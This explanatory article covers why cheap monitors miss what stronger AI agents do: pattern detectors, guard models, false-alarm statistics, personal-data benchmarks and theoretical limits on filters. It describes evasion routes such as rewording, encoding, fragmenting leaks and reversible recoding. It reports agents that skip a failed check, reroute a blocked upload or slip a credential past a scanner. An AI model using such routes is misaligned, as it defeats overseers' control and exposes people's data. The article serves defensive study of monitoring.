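# What cheap monitors miss when they watch stronger AI agents

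## What does it mean for a monitor to be weaker than the agent it watches?

AI agent monitoring means running a separate system beside an AI agent to flag or block actions that look harmful. An agent is a language model run in a loop to complete a task. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a web search, a shell command or an outgoing email. The tool's output joins the conversation, and the next step begins. Companies let agents write software, answer customers and handle records full of personal data (PII), which identifies a person alone or combined with other information. Few companies have the staff to read everything their agents do, so software does the reading. Much of it is cheap and narrow, while the agents can paraphrase, translate, write code and spread a job over hundreds of steps.

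An agent's trace is the full ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats a trace as a list of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and content. In one of the paper's simulated traces, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails them to an attacker at message 68. A monitor is a separate system that reads some part of a trace and decides whether to raise a flag.

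### What a monitor sees, when it judges and how it scores

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by its view (the part of the trace it sees), its cadence (when it judges) and its scoring function.

Designers sometimes narrow a monitor's view on purpose. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and its "auto mode" uses a monitor in place of the user who would otherwise approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into approving an action. They removed tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to arrive there. When they put this material back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions. But without it, if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the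 monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

Auto mode judges each action before it runs. The service described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* may flag an action only after it is complete, when stopping the agent does not undo it. In the phishing trace, a flag at message 71 would come after the passwords had been sent.

The scoring function turns what the monitor sees into a number, and the operator sets a threshold above which that number counts as a flag. Pramod and colleagues had monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and the results depended heavily on what they asked the monitor to rate. One monitor that read the whole conversation and rated its overall intent had an AUROC of only 0.52 on prompt injection, an attack in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool result. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful trace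 above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The same model, reading the same conversation, reached 0.985 when it rated the agent's current action instead.

### How the cheap monitors work

The simplest monitor is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a string. Cisco accepts a 16-digit card number only as four groups of four digits, starting with 4, 51 to 55 or 6011, with the same punctuation throughout. A checksum then doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid card number is divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, for example, gives 30 and passes. One random string in ten also passes, so the checksum rejects about nine in ten of the order and serial numbers that happen to match the pattern.

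Much personal data has no checksum, and some has no fixed format. Microsoft's detection tool Presidio uses a pattern and a checksum to detect card numbers and international bank account numbers, according to its documentation, *PII entities supported by Presidio*. For US Social Security numbers, it uses a pattern and the surrounding words. For people's names and places, it uses "custom logic and context".

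A named-entity tagger finds names in text. The model card for OpenAI's Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that gives every token (a word or piece of a word) one of 33 labels. Each of its eight categories, which include person, address and secret, has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a passage and for a single-token passage. The remaining label marks tokens that fit no category. A second pass picks the most plausible sequence of labels as a whole, so that "Ben Morgan" is tagged as one name rather than two fragments. Users can adjust this pass to redact more or less.

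Regular expressions, word lists and name taggers are pattern-matching monitors, which respond to the form of a text rather than its meaning. A modern tagger is not a perfect fit for this definition, because it uses the surrounding words to tell a private person from a public one. But it detects only the categories it was trained on, so a new policy requires retraining it.

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They have a third label, "controversial", for text that is safe under some policies and unsafe under others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that estimates, after every token of a reply, the probability that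 the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, which catches short harmful answers, or if two in a row score at least 0.70, which catches replies that gradually drift into unsafe content.

Guard models can make crude mistakes. Lenin and colleagues describe false alarms on "coke" the drink and on "kill the lights". The first version of their guard model also got only 13.9% of pairs right in a test where each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer. They needed a second round of training, on examples built around those errors, to correct this.

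Operators put up with such faults because these monitors are fast and cheap. On a single data-centre chip, the HaloGuard model takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each of 64 simultaneous replies. Regular expressions also give the same answer every time for the same string, and an auditor can read the rule. Small monitors can help with privacy too. Privacy Filter can run on a laptop, so, as OpenAI points out, text can stay on the user's machine until the filter has removed the personal data. Sending everything to a large model on someone else's server would disclose the data the operator wants to protect.

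Human review is a poor substitute for automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, though its monitor is a full language model, which is far from the cheapest kind. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is wide.

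### Catches and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful or sensitive items that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates and never lowers either.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day and that 100 of these are leaks. A monitor with a recall of 0.95 catches 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real, which statisticians call precision, is then

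95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

With recall fixed at 0.95, only a very low false-positive rate changes the picture:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Leaks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | about 4,000 | 95 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

Pramod and colleagues set a 10% ceiling on the false-positive rate in their benchmark. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, but even that rate would produce 42 false alarms for each leak. Making the monitor more sensitive would worsen this ratio. If catching the last five leaks raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, each extra leak caught would add about 2,000 false alarms.

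Computer security faced this base-rate problem long before there were AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

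Detectors for agents also raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. Among the language models tested as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

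A monitor can use a lower threshold when the agent handles most false alarms than when an analyst has to review every alert. In auto mode, for example, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Three gaps between monitor and agent

"Weaker" can mean that the monitor checks the form of text while the agent works with its meaning. A rule that looks for dates of birth in numerals misses "she turned forty last Tuesday" and flags the date of a sales meeting. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go off course, a guard built on fixed patterns had a recall of 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless runs. A language model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4% and flagged 5.6% of the harmless runs. At the test's rate of 8.1% harmful runs, about 9% of the pattern guard's alarms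 were real, compared with 60% of the judge's.

A monitor can also be weaker because it sees one step while the agent works across many. Drafting an email may look routine until later messages show what the email was for. Pramod and colleagues measured the effect on decomposition, which means splitting a task into steps that each look harmless. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful traces, while the same model caught 94% when it could see the conversation up to that point.

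Finally, the monitor may have less skill or computing power than the agent. A small model can see the agent's whole trace, read every line of a long code change, and still not understand that the change switches off a safety check. Researchers call it weak-to-strong monitoring when a less capable model monitors a more capable one.

However, general ability is an unreliable guide to how well a monitor detects a particular failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested monitors on runs in which an agent announced success on a task it had failed. It compared a simple classifier, trained to detect this failure from word frequencies and other surface features, with judges built on far more capable large language models that had no such training. When each could flag a tenth of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the strongest judge found 13%. Half of the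 classifier's flags were false alarms, so the researchers recommend using it to choose which runs a person should read, not as a monitor on its own.

A monitor can have one of these gaps without the others. A regular expression can scan a complete trace, while a very capable model may see only a single command. Closing one gap also doesn't close the others. For example, running a word list over more of the agent's history does not help it detect a paraphrase.

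### Three causes of a miss

Some misses happen without anyone trying to hide anything, because ordinary text varies in ways the training data didn't cover. OpenAI says, for example, that Privacy Filter may overlook uncommon personal names, initials, regional naming conventions and new formats for passwords and keys.

Other misses happen when an agent works around a block to finish its task. Anthropic's engineers recorded a case in which a software release failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should stop. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to use a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. An agent can also work around a block openly. The long-running model in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)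 got a credential past a scanner while telling its user that it was doing so.

In deliberate concealment, an agent with its own goal, or an outside attacker who has hijacked the agent, chooses a wording or an order of steps because the monitor will miss it. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it had not seen agents pursue their own goals in practice, though it tested every new model for this.

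Evidence about one of these causes is not evidence about another, and the miss rate of auto mode's monitor has varied with what it was tested on. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an eager agent had overstepped, but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A later version missed 7% of attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, though Anthropic cautions against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

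Repetition also affects the causes differently. If a tagger misses 2% of the names in a sample of ordinary letters, an operator can expect roughly the same rate in next month's letters. But an agent that keeps trying until something gets through needs only one miss, and an agent that knows which kinds of names the tagger tends to miss can use those. Pramod and colleagues likewise say that a good score on their benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional abuse, but is no evidence of how it would perform against an intentional adversary.

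## How much personal data do pattern-matching detectors miss?

A pattern-matching detector may find every item of one type of personal data and none of another, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) measured this on x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for web resources without human approval. Each payment request sends a web address, a description and a reason in plain text to the seller's server and to a service that settles the payment. Any of the three may contain a customer's name or email address.

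Stantchev generated 2,000 sets of these three fields from templates and placed 875 items of personal data in them. One version of the filter used only regular expressions, and the other used Microsoft's Presidio with a name tagger from spaCy, an open-source language library.

| Type of data | Items | Recall, patterns alone | Recall, Presidio with tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
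| International bank account number | 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| US Social Security number | 85 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Card number | 28 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Phone number | 32 | 0.781 | 0.969 |
| Person's name | 321 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| All types | 875 | 0.625 | 0.834 |

A programmer can write a pattern for card numbers in advance, but no regular expression can list every human name. Names made up 37% of the items, so patterns alone could find at most 63%. The tagger found just over half of the names, and the 144 it missed were all but one of the second version's misses. The tagger relies on capital letters and sentence grammar, which a web address such as /records/john-smith/summary lacks. Of the 11 ways in which names appeared in the test, it reliably caught about five, all of them full names in running text.

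With patterns alone, 99% of checks finished within 0.02 milliseconds. Adding the tagger raised that to 5.73 milliseconds, still well under the 50 milliseconds Stantchev had allowed.

The perfect scores come from synthetic English text with most numbers in standard formats, and Stantchev was testing his own software. The score for names also depends on how many he put in web addresses. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) ran the same spaCy model on untidy sentences, where it found 95.1% of the names.

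Presidio was tested on 100 tidy examples and 560 untidy ones, which had typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations, chatty phrasing and mixed languages, but no disguise. It still found every Social Security number and IP address in the untidy text. Its recall on card numbers fell from 0.90 to 0.70, because odd spacing broke the expected pattern, and it missed email addresses in which the writer had spelled out "at" and "dot". Recall on place names fell from 0.725 to 0.457, though the text generator had invented many of the places, such as "Kellieborough", which made them harder to recognise than real ones. Presidio found every date of birth, but about half of its date flags were wrong, because it also flagged bare numbers such as 6574.

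Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right passage. A tool that redacts only what it flagged could leave part of a name or address visible, even when the detection counted as correct.

Published recall also depends on who labelled the test data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared four small detectors, including one they built at Cisco. For each category of personal data, they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then scored the same outputs against the original labels and against new ones that a language model produced from detailed written definitions. On one benchmark, their detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 0.923 under the new labels and 0.237 under the old.

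Many of the old labels marked strings as personal data even though nothing in the text showed what they were. For instance, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was labelled as containing a passport number. The new labels favour Hsu and Berlin's detector because it learned from the same definitions. But when two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases, they agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

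Detection rates also depended on the benchmark. Under the new labels and the same limit on false alarms, an NVIDIA detector found 99.7% of card numbers in one benchmark and 68.5% in the other. Operators who want to know a detector's miss rate have to measure it on their own text.

### The REDACT benchmark

Most tests of this kind cover a few types of data in one or two languages. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built one with 13,427 records, 324,078 labelled items, 51 types of personal data and 25 languages in nine scripts. They varied nine properties of the text, including its language, format, length and subject area. Covering every combination would have taken 10,886,400 records, so they planned the records to include every pair of values, such as Hindi and email, at least once. A language model then wrote each record to its plan. After they removed faulty records and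 near-duplicates, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 for each language. Presidio and OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared in the previous section. GLiNER is a small multilingual tagger that looks for whatever categories the user names. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are general-purpose language models, which received written instructions and no special training. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

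F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1, any overlap counts | F1, exact boundaries | F1, averaged over the 51 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

The last column gives rare types the same weight as common ones. Presidio scored 0.063 there because it scored close to zero on most of the 51 types. Privacy Filter often flagged the right passage with the wrong boundaries, so its score fell by two-thirds when the boundaries had to match exactly.

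Vats and colleagues also labelled how much of each item appeared in the text. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Patterns require the whole format, while a language model can identify a fragment from the words around it.

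Presidio's recall was 0.07 on mentions that the benchmark calls "obfuscated". Many of these are masks such as "[NAME]" that have already replaced the personal data, so missing them leaks nothing. Others are strings with the kind of errors that come from scanning paper documents. The language models also did worse on these masks than on partial mentions. These results don't show how any detector would handle data that an agent had disguised.

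The most sensitive tier covers health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade-union membership, crime and dates of birth. Presidio's recall was 0.07 on this tier, compared with 0.23 on the least sensitive tier. GPT-4.1 reached 0.74 on the most sensitive tier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.77. Apart from dates of birth, the facts in this tier have no fixed format, and a diagnosis, for example, can be one word or a whole paragraph.

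Presidio's overall score would probably be higher on a narrower task. Its F1 was 0.762 on Zafar and Nowaczyk's untidy text, which was mostly English and covered only types of personal data that Presidio supports. Presidio is set up for English by default, and Vats and colleagues describe no separate setup for the other 24 languages. But it also came last of the five in English. The labels also penalise a detector that has a single label for people, because each full name counts as a first name and a surname as well.

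The language models' results may overstate their ability for a different reason. Vats and colleagues point out that generated text tends to state a religion or an illness in plain, distinctive words, which real records may not do. The sensitivity labels are also weakly supported. Human annotators agreed on 90.5% of them, but the paper's kappa of 0.25, which measures agreement beyond chance, implies that they would have agreed on about 87% by luck. Nobody in the test was trying to evade detection, either. REDACT is good evidence that Presidio, without adaptation, misses most of a broad range of personal data, but it is weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap between detectors.

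### Reworded text

A filter that looks for exact matches can miss text that has been reworded, even if the meaning is the same. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early demonstration of this. Language models memorise parts of their training data, including personal details, and can reproduce them. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered an optional filter that blocked suggestions if they matched about 150 characters of public code. To test how well such a filter could work at its best, Ippolito and colleagues built one that stopped every exact copy.

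The researchers split the training data into sequences of ten tokens and kept those that occurred at least ten times. They stored these in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can produce false matches but never misses a stored sequence. Before the language model produced each token, the software checked whether that token would complete a stored sequence. If so, it set the token's probability to zero and the model chose another, so no stored sequence could appear in the output. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of training text.

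The researchers gave models of up to 6 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data, and compared the next 50 tokens the models produced with the original. The filter made the output much less similar to the original, but some continuations were still close copies, with an occasional misspelling, different punctuation mark or synonym. Nobody had asked the models to get round the filter. When the filter ruled out a model's first choice, the next choice often meant much the same, and the model could carry on with the memorised text.

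Changing a few tokens is enough to prevent a match. A passage of 50 tokens contains 41 overlapping sequences of ten. If every tenth token differs from the original, each sequence contains a changed token and none matches the table, even if the other 45 tokens are identical.

Copilot's own filter also let through memorised code with different capital letters, small errors or altered spacing. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching had shown. They warned that their similarity threshold could count too many cases or too few. Many of the copies that got through their filter were lists of numbers.

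These were 2022 models, and they produced near-copies by accident. Today's agents can deliberately reword a paragraph while keeping every fact in it. The filter also had a list of the exact text to block, which a monitor for personal data rarely has. A company can check outgoing messages against its customer database, but that check would miss "the dentist who bought the old lighthouse", even if everyone in the town knows who that is.

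### Identity without identifiers

A text can identify someone even if no single word in it is an identifier. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. For years, removing names and numbers still gave people some practical protection, because tracing them through the remaining details took expertise and a lot of work, but language-model agents can now do much of that work.

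In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They took a few ratings from one person's history, changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. An agent had to find the matching record among 1,000 anonymous ones. With two ratings, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for an agent running on Claude 4.5 and between 56.0% and 60.2% for an algorithm that specialists had designed for this task, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, all of them scored above 97%.

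The film test had a fixed pool of candidates, but Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories from a set that AOL had released in 2006. They had removed histories in which people searched for their own names, and picked ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 cases, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they had chosen promising histories, this rate is not an estimate of the risk to an average user.

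An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. In a controlled test with invented data, an agent running on Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing a task framed as ordinary analysis. A monitor that checked only the user's request would have found nothing to flag.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much a pattern-matching detector helps against this. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. They removed direct identifiers, including every personal name, and asked agents to identify the speaker. The five best systems named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Searching the web helped, but three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from memory alone.

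Wen and Li then ran Presidio over 143 of the interviews that at least one system had already solved. Average accuracy across 12 systems fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and the strongest system's fell from 97.2% to 85.3%. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. The names were already gone, but people could still be identified from ordinary phrasing, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. Few of those words belong to any category that Presidio looks for.

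A detector can learn to look for such combinations instead. Wen and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model on records of successful identifications to mark the phrases the agents had used. Removing those phrases changed 2.64% of the characters and cut average identification accuracy to 35.1%. The training records came from the same systems later used as attackers, so the method may work less well against new ones.

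The researchers also tried telling the agents not to identify anyone, which cut average accuracy to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already turned up the name. A detector that scans only the final answer would miss those cases.

These rates apply to people with an unusually visible presence online. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. They could not confirm these matches because they had no list of true identities. Scientists may be easier to trace, because their projects appear in publications. Wen and Li report that the system described in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same set of interviews.

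### Encoded text

Encoding rewrites a string by a rule that a program can reverse. Software often does this for harmless reasons. Web addresses write the @ sign as %40, and email programs convert attachments to base64, which represents any data with 64 letters, digits and symbols. In base64, "Ben" becomes "QmVu". The base64 alphabet has no @ sign, so a pattern that requires one can't match an email address in this form. A name tagger also misses the encoded "Ben", because "QmVu" looks nothing like a name.

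The standard remedy is to decode text before matching. The scanner finds text that could be encoded, decodes it and checks whether the result is readable. It then runs its patterns on both the original and the decoded text. If the decoded text contains more encoded text, the scanner repeats the process, up to a fixed number of layers.

A related step, normalisation, replaces variants of a character with one standard form. Before Hsu and Berlin searched their test data for words such as "passport", they lowercased the text and applied a Unicode rule that, for example, turns the wide digits common in East Asian text into ordinary ones.

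Tools vary in how much they decode. Stantchev's filter caught every email address in his test, including those with %40 in place of the @ sign. He acknowledges that it does not handle base64, strings split into pieces, or look-alike letters from other alphabets. Secret scanners, which search source code for leaked passwords and keys, often decode more. The open-source Gitleaks and TruffleHog decode base64 before matching. LLM Guard, a library of safety checks for applications that use language models, can flag long, random-looking strings without decoding them, but this causes false alarms on harmless file identifiers.

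Decoding has costs of its own. Any run of letters and digits whose length is a multiple of four is valid base64, so even "lamp" decodes to something, and the scanner has to decide whether the result means anything. Layers multiply the work. With k decoders and up to d layers, a scanner could in principle face

k + k² + … + kᵈ

different orders of decoding, or 155 for five decoders and three layers. Real scanners avoid most of this by giving up on a branch as soon as the output is unreadable.

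A scanner can reverse only the encodings its programmers thought of, and more computing power does not remove this limit. Agents can write code, so they can invent their own formats, and a string in a format the programmers did not anticipate matches none of the scanner's patterns or decoders. After an incident, the programmers can add a decoder for that format, but the scanner will still miss other formats it has no decoder for.

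A detector can miss even cases that its listed rules are meant to cover. Copilot's documentation said that its filter ignored differences in spacing, but Ippolito and colleagues saw it let through copies that differed in spacing. They suspected that the filter treated tabs and spaces as different characters. Decoding also requires the detector to see a complete encoded string, so it doesn't help with messages that an agent hides in ordinary-looking prose or sends in fragments over several steps.

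### Language models as detectors

The REDACT results partly support replacing the patterns with a language model that reads for meaning. The two language models led in all 25 languages, and the better one had three times Presidio's F1, though its score was still only 0.636. Stronger models have come out since, and we can't infer their miss rates from these figures.

Small language models make errors that pattern-matching detectors do not. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested a model with 3 billion parameters. On untidy text, it had the best F1 of their three detectors (0.848), but it missed 21.3% of the items and found only 77.7% of the names, while the spaCy tagger found 95.1%. For 14 of the 560 examples, its output was too malformed for the software to read.

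Some of those misses would do little harm in practice. The model's recall on card numbers was only 0.543, largely because it labelled many of them as Social Security numbers. It also labelled city names as part of longer addresses. A tool that blacks out everything the model flags would still have removed both. Hsu and Berlin point out that a wrong label matters more when the response depends on the category. A company might block tax numbers but only log phone numbers.

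Larger models can fail to recognise even a person's name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. They put the names into short texts where each could refer to a person or to something else. In one, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and suspects that the culprit has left. Adomite is a surname, but most of the models took it for a substance.

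Ten language models found between 47% and 80% of ambiguous names on average, compared with between 87% and nearly 100% of common American first names. GPT-4o found only 10% of the names that resembled minerals, and its answer changed with the surrounding text for at least 40% of the ambiguous names. Flair, a conventional name tagger, found 76% of the ambiguous names, more than most of the language models.

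The test is deliberately hard. In a survey that focused on names the models tended to get wrong, human volunteers recognised only about half of the ambiguous names they saw. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, a detector that overlooks unusual names gives the people who have them less protection than it gives people with common names.

Unlike regular expressions, language models can also mistake the text they are checking for instructions. Pham and colleagues tested a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations without revealing who took part. Some test conversations included a harmless request, meant for a different assistant, to keep an unusual name as written. Ambiguous names were about four times as likely to appear in the summary when the conversation included that request.

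Language models face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as other detectors. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) describes tests on written accounts of road crashes, where most street names identify the crash site and few are part of a home address. A model with 27 billion parameters found 89% of home addresses, but only 61% of the addresses it flagged were home addresses. A more elaborate system with a checking step had no false alarms but found only 64% of home addresses.

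Speed and price are harder to determine. Zafar and Nowaczyk call language models orders of magnitude slower and more expensive than the alternatives, but they give no timings. Vats and colleagues tested on 1,000 records instead of all 13,427, mainly because the most capable models were expensive to run. Even specialised detectors vary widely in speed. Hsu and Berlin measured about 20 milliseconds per text for their own detector and 174 for Privacy Filter. They suggest running a small detector on everything and sending only what it flags to a more expensive one, which saves money but cannot recover anything the small detector misses.

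Patterns and language models can also divide the work by type of data. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used regular expressions for items with a fixed format and GPT-4o for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. GPT-4o also resolved cases where several patterns matched the same string. Across 13 combinations of language and country, this system's recall was 0.605, compared with 0.437 for GPT-4o alone and 0.362 for conventional taggers. Rajgarhia and colleagues caution against a direct comparison with the taggers, which covered only a few broad categories while the test covered more than 300. Under scoring that required exact boundaries, the combined system failed to mark about 40% of the items correctly, in text that nobody had tried to disguise.

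## What can be proved about a filter weaker than the model it checks?

Better detectors could lower measured miss rates. Some researchers have tried to determine, with proofs instead of tests, whether some misses would remain however much detectors improved. Their proofs concern filters, which are monitors that pass or block a single text, either a language model's prompt or its output.

### Undecidable meaning

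*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on listed words, concerns the characters of a text, and a program can always check it. A semantic rule, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud, concerns what a text means or does. The paper argues that no program can enforce semantic rules correctly in every case.

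The first argument is about text that is itself a program, since language models read and write code. It uses a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a given kind of behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

No checker can always tell whether a program would ever delete a user's files. If one could, someone could write a program that runs any other program in a sealed simulation and deletes the files once the simulation finishes. The checker's verdict on this new program would reveal whether the simulated one ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

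Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real computers. A program with finite memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker could in principle watch until it did. In practice this could take far too long, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

No checker can be right about every program, but the theorem also allows a cautious filter that blocks every program it fails to verify, if false alarms are acceptable. Most of what a monitor for personal data looks for is not program behaviour, and finding a card number in an email is decidable. In a later version of the paper, *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) summarise the result as a limit on judging text in general, although their discussion restricts the proof to programs.

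### Reversible recoding

The second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule a user gives it, and the user knows how to reverse it. The user can learn as much from the rewritten answer as from the original, so Glukhov and colleagues require a filter that blocks either one to block the other.

Suppose there are only four possible messages, A, B, C and D, and D is forbidden. A user could have told the model to swap A and D, so that "A" stands for D. A filter that sees only the output can't tell whether this happened, so it must block A too. The same reasoning applies to B and C. With any number of messages, the filter must either block everything or permit everything.

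This conclusion depends on a very demanding standard: a filter must block any text that someone might decode into something forbidden. Such a filter would have to block "See you at noon", because two people could have agreed on a secret meaning. The theorem shows that a filter cannot certify an output as harmless from the output alone. It gives no estimate of how often real outputs have a second meaning, and a filter that catches plain-text leaks will still catch them.

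Real filters also have advantages that the theorem leaves out. The model has to apply the rule accurately, and Glukhov and colleagues doubted that 2023 language models could always do this without tools such as a code interpreter. Users rarely know exactly what a filter permits, so they would have to rely on a general-purpose encoding, which often looks odd. A monitor that reads the user's messages may also see the instruction to recode. Glukhov and colleagues answer that the instruction can itself be a program, so predicting its effect is again an undecidable problem.

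We can again be certain about what a filter lets through if it permits only outputs from a pre-approved list, but this makes the model much less useful.

### A puzzle that takes time to solve

In the recoding argument, the filter fails because it lacks a secret that the user has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can also fail because it lacks time. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must be done one after another.

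For a small example, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The answer is 16. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so adding a second computer would not make the work faster.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For any starting number not divisible by 7 or 11, the remainders of its powers after division by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the final remainder is 2⁴ = 16.

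In general, the puzzle is to find r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two primes p and q, and t is the number of squarings. The shortcut is to compute e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n.

The number 77 is too small for a real puzzle, because anyone can factor it and the results above soon repeat. Real puzzles use a number with hundreds of digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If t is a billion, the puzzle's maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings in a row.

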